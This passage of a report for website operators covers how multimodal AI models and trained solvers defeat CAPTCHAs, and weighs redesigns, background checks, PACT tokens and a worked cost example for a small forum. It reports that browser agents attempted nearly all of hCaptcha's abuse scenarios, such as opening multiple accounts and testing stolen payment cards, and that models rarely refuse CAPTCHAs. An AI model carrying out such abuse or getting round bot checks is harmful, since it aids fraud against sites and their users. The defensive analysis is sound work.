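Two earlier redesigns also aim for tasks that suit human vision better than a model's. For *IllusionCAPTCHA*, Ding and Chen (2025) first tested existing CAPTCHAs and found that models solved most of them but struggled with those that need complex reasoning. Most people also needed a second attempt at those. The new puzzles rely on visual illusions, and Ding and Chen report that the models failed them every time, while people passed at the first attempt more often than on other CAPTCHAs. Wang and colleagues describe the models' performance in the same study as near random guessing. The difference matters to an operator because a program that guesses gets through some of the time.

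*Spatial CAPTCHA* (2025) generates seven kinds of spatial reasoning puzzle, each with a checkable answer and an adjustable difficulty. People solved nearly all of them, while leading models did much worse. Visitors only have to give an answer, but the designers want to add versions in which visitors move or line up objects. They also suggest collecting people's answers to train models in spatial reasoning, though this would help train the models used to attack the CAPTCHA.

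### Solvers that train on the new puzzle

The models in these tests had no special training on the puzzles. An attacker who keeps targeting one site can train a solver for its puzzles, and three recent projects show how well such solvers work.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 12,000 CaptchaArena puzzles, 600 of each type. This raised its average first-attempt score from 11.4% to 70.5%, slightly above Gemini 3.5 Flash at 69.2%. Further practice in the browser brought the score to 71.7%, and with five attempts per puzzle the model reached 86.8%.

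Much of that gain came from the model learning to submit its answers. On the four types that submit automatically, the score rose from 56.6% to 81.8%, which is a fairer measure of how much the model learned about the puzzles. Six of the 20 types reuse some pictures between training and testing, which may have inflated the result. In Image Matching, 276 of the 282 test pictures had appeared in training.

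The trained model solved 51.0% of the puzzles in Open CaptchaWorld, an outside collection with the same 20 types it had trained on but different pictures and layouts. It solved only 20.0% of the puzzles in Halligan's benchmark, another outside collection, which has none of those types. The collections differ in difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a new rule lowers a trained solver's success rate much more than new pictures do.

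Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaMind*, trained a smaller, open seven-billion-parameter model on 16,000 generated puzzles of eight types. It solved 82.9% of new puzzles, compared with 47.4% for the best off-the-shelf model, Claude Sonnet 4, and 54.7% for Halligan. On 100 screenshots from live websites, the trained model solved 71.0%, with a 95% interval of 61% to 80%. The test covered only the picture puzzle, not the behavioural checks around it.

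The eight types include a dice puzzle, and CaptchaMind solved 72.5% of the dice puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 75.5% of the same puzzles without CaptchaMind's training, so they must be much easier than the ones in CaptchaArena, and the result does not show that training has overcome Dice Count. The sample in the CaptchaMind paper has eight dice in one picture, while CaptchaArena shows up to six pictures with several dice in each. An operator can probably make a dice puzzle as hard as they want by adding dice, but each added die also makes the puzzle take people longer.

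Training was easy to arrange because the puzzles were easy to copy. When the CaptchaMind team asked 50 volunteers to tell its generated puzzles from real ones, the volunteers were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. An attacker who can imitate a puzzle this well does not need to collect thousands of examples from the site. Anyone who rebuilds a generator like the one Liu and colleagues designed gets endless training puzzles with perfect answers, though they present the endless supply as a strength because a solver cannot memorise the puzzles.

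Even without a generator, a human solving service would label 12,000 puzzles for $12 to $48, at 0.1 to 0.4 cents per answer. The computing and the work of setting up the training would cost far more.

Trained solvers also continue to improve. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), adding training examples in which the model noticed and corrected its own mistakes raised the success rate on seven puzzle types from 62.9% to 71.9%. Success on sliders rose most, by 21.9 points. But according to Zhang and colleagues, these models did worse than their untrained versions on some types that were not in their training data. This is further evidence that training works best on puzzles the attacker already knows.

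### When the operator keeps changing the pictures

An operator can also keep the puzzle's rule and alter the images slightly, in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a particular classifier. Salman and Bicakci defeated their own fast classifier this way, but it recovered after being retrained on a general model's answers. The general model could still supply those answers because the alterations only reduced its accuracy from 78.7% to 75.0%.

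They then simulated a year in which the operator made new changes to the images every month, designed to make its own copy of the solver's classifier misclassify them. Before retraining, the solver's average accuracy was between 28% and 59%, depending on how closely the operator could copy the classifier. After retraining, it returned to between 60% and 64% every time.

Labels from a small open model that labelled about 70% of the altered pictures correctly helped the solver recover as much as perfect labels did. Salman and Bicakci explain that the model's mistakes made the solver differ from the operator's copy, so alterations aimed at the copy had less effect. Recovering also reduced the solver's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 83% to about 73%.

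These percentages are for single pictures, not whole puzzles. If a grid has three matching pictures and the classifier recognises each 65% of the time, it finds all three only 27% of the time (0.65³). The alterations may therefore reduce success on whole puzzles more than accuracy on single pictures, although the solver can pass doubtful pictures to the general model. On unaltered pictures, the combined system passed all 100 of its live sessions on Google's reCAPTCHA demonstration page and solved 87.9% of the puzzles at the first attempt.

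An operator who relies on altered images would have to alter them again every month for a partial and temporary effect. Changing the rule takes more design work, but the solver needs longer to adapt. Rewording only the instruction, which Wang and colleagues also suggest, is the weakest option, because agents such as Halligan rarely fail because they misunderstand it.

### Visitors with disabilities

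Making a picture puzzle harder causes the most difficulty for people who see poorly, cannot use a mouse precisely or struggle with puzzles. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend accessible alternatives. Liu and colleagues mention other formats and adjustable difficulty as future work. They report the age, education and expertise of participants in their second human study, but not whether they had disabilities.

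The usual standard is the *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines* (WCAG) 2.2, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2023. It has no ban on CAPTCHAs, but several of its requirements bear on a redesign:

- A CAPTCHA needs a text description of its purpose and an alternative that uses a different sense, such as sound instead of sight.
- Anything that works by dragging also needs a way to do it with single clicks or taps, unless dragging is essential.
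- Things to click should measure at least 24 by 24 pixels, with some exceptions. The circle around an eye on a half-size picture falls short of that.
- Logging in must not depend on a test of memory, calculation or puzzle-solving unless there is another way in. Recognising objects is exempt from this rule at the middle of the three levels of WCAG, which is the level most laws and policies refer to, but not at the highest.

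The requirement about logging in conflicts with the advice to add counting and arithmetic. A login page can ask users to select the fox, because object recognition is exempt, but one that asks them to add up dice would need to offer another way in. The W3C's separate note *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* goes further and argues that interactive tests by their nature shut out many people with disabilities, so it also looks at checks that need no puzzle.

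A bot can also choose any alternative version offered to visitors, such as an audio puzzle for blind people, and speech recognition may make that version easier to solve than the picture. The operator has to test every version with the same solvers and judge the CAPTCHA by the weakest one.

### A test plan

Before testing, an operator should set the minimum share of people who must pass on the first attempt and the highest solver pass rate the site can tolerate. The solver limit depends on what a pass is worth to an attacker. The sample sizes below assume that at least 90% of people should pass and that no solver may pass more than 5% of the time, both at the usual 95% confidence level.

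| Who or what attempts the puzzle | Sample | Result that sinks the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| People using their own phones and computers, first attempt only | 300 people, one puzzle each | More than 19 fail |
| People with disabilities, using their usual equipment | Several people for each kind of impairment | Someone has no workable way through |
| Off-the-shelf models from at least four companies, including a cheap open one | 200 new puzzles for each model | Any model solves more than 3 |
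| An agent that splits the puzzle into steps and works in a browser | 200 new puzzles | It solves more than 3 |
| A small open model trained on the operator's own puzzles | 200 new puzzles after each round of training | It passes the limit after only a few hundred examples |

The human test needs many people because attempts by one person are not independent. Each participant should see the puzzle once, as a visitor to a website would. A hundred people would be too few, because the puzzle would pass only if at most four of them failed, and a puzzle that 95% of the public can solve would fail this test more than half the time. The operator should record how long each person takes and how many give up, and should look at older people and phone users separately. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, one participant in the second group failed a third of the puzzles, which the group's average did not show.

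The same people should also try the old puzzle so that the operator can tell whether the new version is worse. If the redesign changes two things, the operator should test each change in a separate version. For the eyes puzzle, one group could click anywhere on the animal, another could type the number of visible eyes, and a third could click the eyes. If models fail only when they have to click precisely, the counting makes the puzzle harder for people without making it more secure.

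The operator should test solvers on puzzles generated for the test and never published. With 200 puzzles, the operator can show that a solver's true success rate is below 5% even if it solves three, while 30 puzzles are too few to show this even if it solves none. The operator should let the models reason for as long as a live session would allow, record how far each click lands from its target, and calculate each model's cost per solve.

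The trained solver is useful for measuring how many examples it needs to learn a puzzle, since it will probably learn most picture puzzles eventually. In CaptchaArena, 600 examples per type were enough for Rotation Match but not for Patch Select or Dice Count. An operator can train the solver on 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples and see when its score passes the limit. If 100 examples are enough, the puzzle will not keep out anyone who wants to get through for long.

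The tests then need repeating whenever a major company releases a new model. GPT-5 mostly failed Place Dot, but GPT-5.4, released seven months later, mostly solved it, so a yearly test could have missed the change for months. Each retest should use newly generated puzzles and include one old model as a control. If the old model's score has also risen, the new puzzles are easier than the last set, and the newer model may not have improved.

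Wang and colleagues advise operators to watch the live site between retests for a sudden rise in the pass rate or solving times that start to bunch together, since either can mean that a program has learned to solve the puzzle. An operator who has already tested a second redesign can switch to it that day. Starting from an idea would take several weeks, because the operator would have to recruit 300 people and train a solver.

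## Choosing defences beyond the puzzle

A service that uses human solvers can get past any puzzle that people can solve, however well it resists models. Most large CAPTCHA services therefore judge the visitor as well as the answer. According to Google Cloud's *reCAPTCHA*, the service has worked mainly in the background since 2020. It gives each visitor a risk score, and the website decides how to use that score.

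### What the services examine

The services keep their formulas secret, but they disclose many of the inputs they use. One is the visitor's internet address. A service can check whether an address has recently sent abusive traffic, which network it belongs to, and how many requests it is making now. Sun (2026), in *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*, reports Plesner's account that repeated solves from one address led to harder puzzles or blocks. So even an accurate solver needs a supply of fresh addresses.

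Address checks also flag visitors who have done nothing wrong. Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives three reasons why a visitor may see a warning about "automated queries". Someone on the same office VPN or public Wi-Fi may be sending abusive traffic, the internet provider may have assigned an address with a bad history, or the website may be under attack.

Browser data can also help identify bots. Cloudflare's *Turnstile Privacy Addendum* lists the TLS fingerprint, which is the pattern of encryption options a program offers when it opens a secure connection, and the User-Agent header, in which a browser gives its name and version. A script is exposed if its User-Agent header names Safari but its TLS fingerprint matches a programming library. Turnstile also runs small JavaScript tests in the browser. Cloudflare says these include computational puzzles, checks for functions that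 a real browser should have, and tests for human behaviour. Visitors never see a picture puzzle and at most have to tick a checkbox.

Other signals come from what the visitor does. hCaptcha's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions mouse movements and time spent on the site. Google sets a cookie for its risk analysis and uses the visitor's past interactions.

Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* gives the site a score for each request, from 0.0 (very likely a bot) to 1.0 (very likely a good interaction). Google suggests starting with a threshold of 0.5 but advises sites to watch their own traffic before acting on the scores. It also recommends responses other than blocking, such as asking a low-scoring visitor to confirm an email address at login or sending a risky comment to a moderator, which delay a wrongly scored visitor instead of shutting them out.

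### How well background checks work

Vendors' accuracy claims are hard to use. hCaptcha advertises 99.9% accuracy with almost no false positives. But if 999 of every 1,000 visitors were people, a check that never flagged anybody would also be 99.9% accurate. An operator needs to know both the share of bots the check catches and the share of people it flags by mistake.

Attacks on live services are more informative. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's program got through more than nine in ten reCAPTCHA sessions without any browsing history. Human solving services charge the same for passing checks that may show no puzzle as for other modern CAPTCHAs. Replacing a puzzle with a background check may therefore spare visitors some trouble without raising the price of a pass.

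Google Cloud suggests judging the scores by what happened afterwards. For example, an operator can check whether users who logged in with low scores went on to send spam, or whether a high-scoring password reset turned out to be a hijacking. This works only if some low-scoring visitors get in, because an operator who blocks all of them won't find out how many were people.

### Privacy and visitors without JavaScript

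Background checks collect data about every visitor, including the many who would never have seen a puzzle. In the privacy notice it drafts for its customers, hCaptcha acknowledges that visitors aren't warned about the analysis if they aren't shown a challenge. On Android, according to Google Cloud's *Prepare for Google Play's data disclosure requirements*, reCAPTCHA also collects information about how people use the app, such as which sections they tap.

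The website operator is largely responsible for this data. Since 2 April 2026, Google has processed reCAPTCHA data only on its customers' behalf, which makes the operator the sole "data controller", the party that decides why and how the data is used. Google Cloud advises customers to check that their privacy notices cover this. Cloudflare also acts on the operator's behalf when it blocks bots, but it is a controller itself when it uses the same signals to improve its detection.

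People who protect their privacy have the most trouble with these checks. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, describes how using private windows, VPNs and anti-fingerprinting tools leads to registration walls, block pages and endless CAPTCHAs. Some sites then demand an email address or ask visitors to turn off their VPN, which exposes the information they were trying to keep private.

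When visitors switch off JavaScript, a site has even less to examine. Help Net Security points out that it cannot track the mouse or time the clicks, so it has to rely almost entirely on the puzzle. The server still receives the visitor's address and details of how the browser connects, but users of an anonymising network share addresses with many other people. Since a short program can solve some of the puzzles on such sites, their operators would do better to limit what a new account may do, or to require an invitation from an existing member.

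### The main options

| Defence | What it can stop | Cost to visitors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits and account checks | Large numbers of sign-ups from one address, mailbox or phone | Small for most, larger on shared networks | Attackers can buy more addresses and accounts |
| Proof of work | Floods of very cheap requests | Some seconds of computing and some battery | Computing costs attackers little |
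| Device attestation | Bots that don't run on approved devices | None with an approved device, possibly exclusion without one | Manufacturers decide which devices count |
| Anonymous credentials | High volume from anyone without many real accounts | Little, if the browser supports them | Still a proposal, and only as strong as the cheapest accepted account |
| Signed agent identity | Bots that pretend to be a known agent | None | Other bots need not sign anything |

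Rate limits cap the number of sign-ups from one internet address, and email confirmation lets the operator do the same for each mailbox. In Cloudmark's old price list, a bulk-bought Yahoo or Hotmail account cost 1 cent, 2.5 to 10 times what a human solving service charges for a CAPTCHA. An attacker who owns a domain can create any number of mailboxes on it, so the operator should also limit sign-ups from each unfamiliar domain.

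Phone numbers usually cost more than mailboxes, but verifying them by text exposes the website to another kind of fraud. Google Cloud describes schemes in which fraudsters use bots to request thousands of verification texts to premium-rate numbers, then collect a share of the fees the website pays to send them.

**Proof of work** makes the visitor's browser do a calculation that is slow to do and quick to check. If a rented processor core costs 2 cents an hour, a two-second calculation costs an attacker about 0.001 cents. To cost as much as a solving service that charges 0.2 cents per solve, the calculation would have to run for six minutes on that core, and longer on an old phone. ramimac.me's *A History of Human Interaction Proofs* notes that proof of work doesn't show that a visitor is human. Cloudflare uses it as one signal among several, which makes more sense than relying on it alone.

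**Device attestation** uses a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each device to prove that the device is genuine and runs approved software. In 2022, Apple introduced Private Access Tokens, which rely on attestation. Tatoris and Guerreiro, in *Private Access Tokens*, predicted that the tokens would remove nearly all CAPTCHAs for people with supported iPhones and Macs. A device receives a limited batch of single-use tokens, and websites cannot use them to link its visits.

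The limit on tokens matters more than the hardware. If an attacker buys phones for $50 each and each phone can earn ten tokens a day, a token costs about 1.4 cents over a year, several times the price of a human solve. Without the limit, the cost per token would fall close to zero.

Mozilla objects that attestation gives manufacturers control over who can use the web. Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal would have attested to the browser as well as the device, which Mozilla argues would have let sites shut out any new browser. Google abandoned the proposal in 2023. Apple's tokens reveal less, but they still require a device that its owner does not fully control.

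heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* describes another use of the phone, a challenge Google introduced in April 2026 in which the visitor scans a QR code. It is part of Fraud Defense, a wider Google service that now includes reCAPTCHA. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* call the QR challenge "AI-resistant", but Google still labels it experimental, and it needs a fairly recent iPhone, iPad or Android device with Google Play Services. People without one can choose a picture or audio puzzle instead. Bots can do the same, so the QR code will stop few determined attackers while that choice remains.

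### PACT: proving scarcity without proving identity

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) are the most ambitious attempt to replace the puzzle. Mozilla, Cloudflare, Google and others sketched the design at a workshop in May 2026. According to TechSpot, Microsoft and Shopify are also involved, and the group plans to submit the design for standardisation.

PACT lets a site enforce a rate limit by tying each visitor to something that is hard to get in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a long-standing account. It is not designed to identify visitors or to verify that they are human.

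Suppose someone pays for a VPN and wants to join a forum. The process would run as follows:

1. The VPN company acts as an "Anchor" and gives the customer's browser a few tokens called Endorsements.
2. The forum, or a company working for it, acts as the "Moderator" and decides which Anchors it trusts.
3. The browser spends one Endorsement and proves that it came from some Anchor on the Moderator's list, without revealing which one.
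4. The Moderator issues a Credential, which holds a hidden balance. The forum can raise the balance after good behaviour, lower it after abuse, or cut the visitor off, but it learns only whether the balance is high enough.

The forum cannot link one visit to the next, and the VPN company cannot see where its customer spent the Endorsement.

Because of this privacy, the Moderator cannot tell which Anchor vouched for a visitor, so it cannot give a paying subscriber a higher starting balance than someone with a free account. Mozilla accepts that the balance has to suit the weakest Anchor on the list. If that Anchor gave five Endorsements to every webmail account, and such accounts cost 1 cent each, an attacker could buy a Credential for 0.2 cents, about the price of a CAPTCHA solve.

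Newcomers are another weak point. A visitor without Endorsements could earn a Credential by solving a CAPTCHA, which keeps the system open but lets an attacker do the same. Moderators also need to identify careless Anchors without learning which one vouched for whom, so Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports that reveal only totals. Mozilla says the whole design still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis. PACT would not help visitors who switch JavaScript off, because websites would call it from JavaScript.

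Mozilla suggests two ways PACT could cover AI agents. An agent could carry its user's Credentials, so that the user answers for its behaviour, or the company that runs the agent could vouch for it as an Anchor. The second would cover an agent acting on its own if its operator vouched for it, so Search Engine Journal's objection that PACT does nothing about such agents holds only for those nobody vouches for.

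### Agents that declare themselves

Digital signatures are a simpler approach for agents. The company behind an agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. A website can then check that a request comes from that company, which it cannot do with a User-Agent header because any program can copy one. Google's Fraud Defense already lets customers set separate rules for verified bots, and its dashboard distinguishes verified agents from suspected ones.

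A signature identifies the company but not what the user has asked the agent to do. hCaptcha tested browser agents, including ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on 20 abuse scenarios such as opening multiple accounts and testing stolen payment cards. It reports that the agents attempted nearly every request. hCaptcha sells protection against such agents, so it has an interest in the result, but the scenarios show why an operator should apply rate limits to signed agents too.

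### What model providers do

Providers could, in principle, stop their models from solving CAPTCHAs. When OpenAI launched its browser agent, Operator, in January 2025, it said it had trained the agent to ask the user to take over at a CAPTCHA. A rule like this applies to one product, and the company's other models may behave differently when a researcher or attacker calls them directly.

In CaptchaArena, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 submitted answers to nearly all the puzzles, so they can have refused at most 0.1% and 1.2% of them, respectively. The models might be more cautious on a real sign-up form than on CaptchaArena's test page, but the Claude model in the Anthropic transcript that Schneier discussed did not refuse either.

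Refusals are also hard to design well. A request to find the fox in nine pictures looks like any other question about an image, and a blind person may have a good reason to ask a model for help with a CAPTCHA. Attackers can get round refusals or use open models with few restrictions.

Wang and colleagues reported their findings to six companies in early 2026. Google reviewed the report and closed it as out of scope because it did not describe a technical vulnerability in Google's infrastructure. OpenAI explained where to send such reports, Anthropic acknowledged receipt, and hCaptcha forwarded the report to an internal team. Cloudflare and Alibaba sent routine replies.

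Google's answer is defensible, because a model that solves a puzzle correctly is working as intended. It also shows how the problem can end up as no company's responsibility. The model provider receives an ordinary picture question and the CAPTCHA provider receives a correct answer, while the website gets the spam. Operators should not count on any of these companies to fix it soon.

### Evidence from real abuse

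There is much less published evidence that attackers use multimodal models to solve CAPTCHAs than laboratory evidence that they could. Wang and colleagues say that solving services now use models, but their only evidence is the services' own websites, which are advertising. Halligan's month as a worker on 2Captcha showed that an agent could do the job, but it was a research project and does not show how many other workers are programs.

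Known cases of abuse mainly involve older methods of getting past CAPTCHAs. In December 2023 Microsoft used a court order to take down websites run by a group it calls Storm-1152, which sold fake Microsoft accounts and a CAPTCHA-solving service. In April 2025 the security company SentinelOne described AkiraBot, a program that had spammed at least 80,000 websites. AkiraBot used an OpenAI model to write its messages, but it relied on browser imitation and paid solving services to get past the CAPTCHAs.

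These cases are too few to show how common model-based solving is, and most predate the current generation of models. A website also cannot tell from a valid token whether a person or a model solved the puzzle. Mozilla overstates the evidence when it says bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people. That is true of some puzzle types, but on CaptchaArena people still did far better overall than the best off-the-shelf model.

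### Drop the puzzle, keep it or redesign it

The first reason to drop visible puzzles is that they cost honest visitors at least six times as much as they cost bots. At CaptchaArena's average of 8.5 seconds, a puzzle costs each visitor about 2.4 cents if their time is worth $10 an hour, while an attacker pays a solving service 0.1 to 0.4 cents. This doesn't count the people who give up or can't see the pictures. Companies that sell things online have a further reason. InfoQ's *Google Introduces Cloud Fraud Defense as Successor to reCAPTCHA* (2026) quotes a Google product manager as saying that "friction kills conversion".

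One argument for keeping puzzles is that even a small cost per attempt matters when most attempts earn nothing, as when an attacker tests stolen passwords. Puzzles also stop simple scripts that cannot solve them, and they give people flagged for a suspicious IP address or an unusual browser a way to get in.

Operators can keep most of this benefit without showing everyone a puzzle. hCaptcha's *Invisible Captcha* describes a mode that aims to challenge fewer than 0.1% of real people. If the mode meets that target, the average cost to an honest visitor falls from 2.4 cents to about 0.002 cents, while flagged bots still incur the full cost. hCaptcha also says that a purely passive mode, with no challenges, protects less well than its active modes.

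Those who want to redesign puzzles can reply that both other positions depend on watching visitors. A good puzzle needs no browsing history, approved phone or existing account, and it treats a Tor user like everyone else. It relies on a gap between people and models, and the results in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* show that this gap still exists.

The best defence depends on the attacker. Redesigning the puzzle works against models only while people still solve it better than models do, and it does almost nothing against paid workers, who appear in more of the known cases than models do. It also requires repeated tests with hundreds of people, which large CAPTCHA providers can afford but small sites cannot. Most operators would do better to drop the puzzle for ordinary visitors and keep one for those the background check flags as suspicious. Redesign makes the most sense for sites that agents visit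 on behalf of real users, such as ticket sellers, because those users have no reason to hire a solving service.

### A worked decision for a small forum

In this example, a hobby forum gets 50 real sign-ups a day. A spammer makes 1,000 attempts a day from 100 internet addresses and earns 2 cents from each account before a moderator removes it. These numbers are invented, but the solving costs come from the studies of models and human services.

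The forum could use an image grid and allow three attempts. A cheap model such as Qwen3-VL, which solved over 80% of the animal grids in *COGNITION*, would pass 99.2% of sessions at about 0.04 cents per solve. If the forum instead used a hardened puzzle that no model can solve, the spammer would pay people up to 0.4 cents per solve, and the table assumes they always pass.

| Defences in place | Spam accounts per day | Spammer's cost per account | Spammer's daily result |
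|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 cents | $20.00 profit |
| Image grid | 992 | 0.04 cents | $19.44 profit |
| Puzzle that no model can solve | 1,000 | 0.4 cents | $16.00 profit |
| Image grid, two sign-ups a day per address | 200 | 0.04 cents | $3.92 profit |
| The same, with email confirmation at 1 cent per mailbox | 200 | 1.04 cents | $1.92 profit |
| The same, with first posts held for review | 200 | 1.04 cents | $1.88 loss |
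| The same, without the image grid | 200 | 1 cent | $1.80 loss |

The last two rows assume that moderators reject 95% of the spam before anyone sees it, which cuts the value of an account from 2 cents to 0.1 cents. Holding first posts makes the attack unprofitable. With that in place, removing the grid changes the spammer's result by 8 cents a day, so the forum has little reason to show the grid to 50 people.

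The address limit has a large effect in the table, but the spammer could rent more addresses. That would help the spammer while each account makes a profit, but once first posts are held, it would only add to the losses. Sign-ups over the limit should go to an approval queue instead of being rejected, because many real people may share one address.

Moderators would still have to read up to 200 held posts a day, which would take up to 33 minutes at ten seconds each. A background check that caught 90% of the bots would leave 20 posts, or about three minutes of work. If it also flagged 2% of real people, that would be one person a day, whom a moderator could approve by hand.

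Turnstile is the best option on price here. Cloudflare's free plan covers unlimited challenges on up to 20 widgets. The forum's 1,050 attempts a day come to about 31,500 a month, which would put the forum in Google's $8 tier. hCaptcha's free accounts always show a challenge, and its mostly hidden mode is available only from the Pro plan up, at $99 a month.

The forum's server also has to verify each token. Otherwise, a bot can skip the widget and send the form directly. Cloudflare's dashboard warns customers when a widget has no matching verification requests, which means the check runs in the browser but the server isn't verifying the result. Visitors without JavaScript can't get a token, so the forum should offer them a plain form that leads to the approval queue.

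The 90% and 2% figures are guesses, so the operator should measure them. For the first two weeks, the forum can record the result of each check without acting on it, then compare the results with which accounts turned out to be spam. Turnstile's free analytics go back only seven days, so the forum has to keep its own records.

If the check flagged 10% of real people, five a day would have to wait for approval. A picture puzzle would then be worth adding, but only for flagged visitors. At CaptchaArena's human success rate, nearly everyone who can see the pictures would get in within three attempts.

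The decision also depends on what a new account provides straight away. If each one came with $5 of free computing time, holding first posts would do nothing, and paying 1 cent for a mailbox and 0.4 cents for a solved CAPTCHA would not discourage anyone. The operator would have to ask for a payment card or release the computing time gradually.
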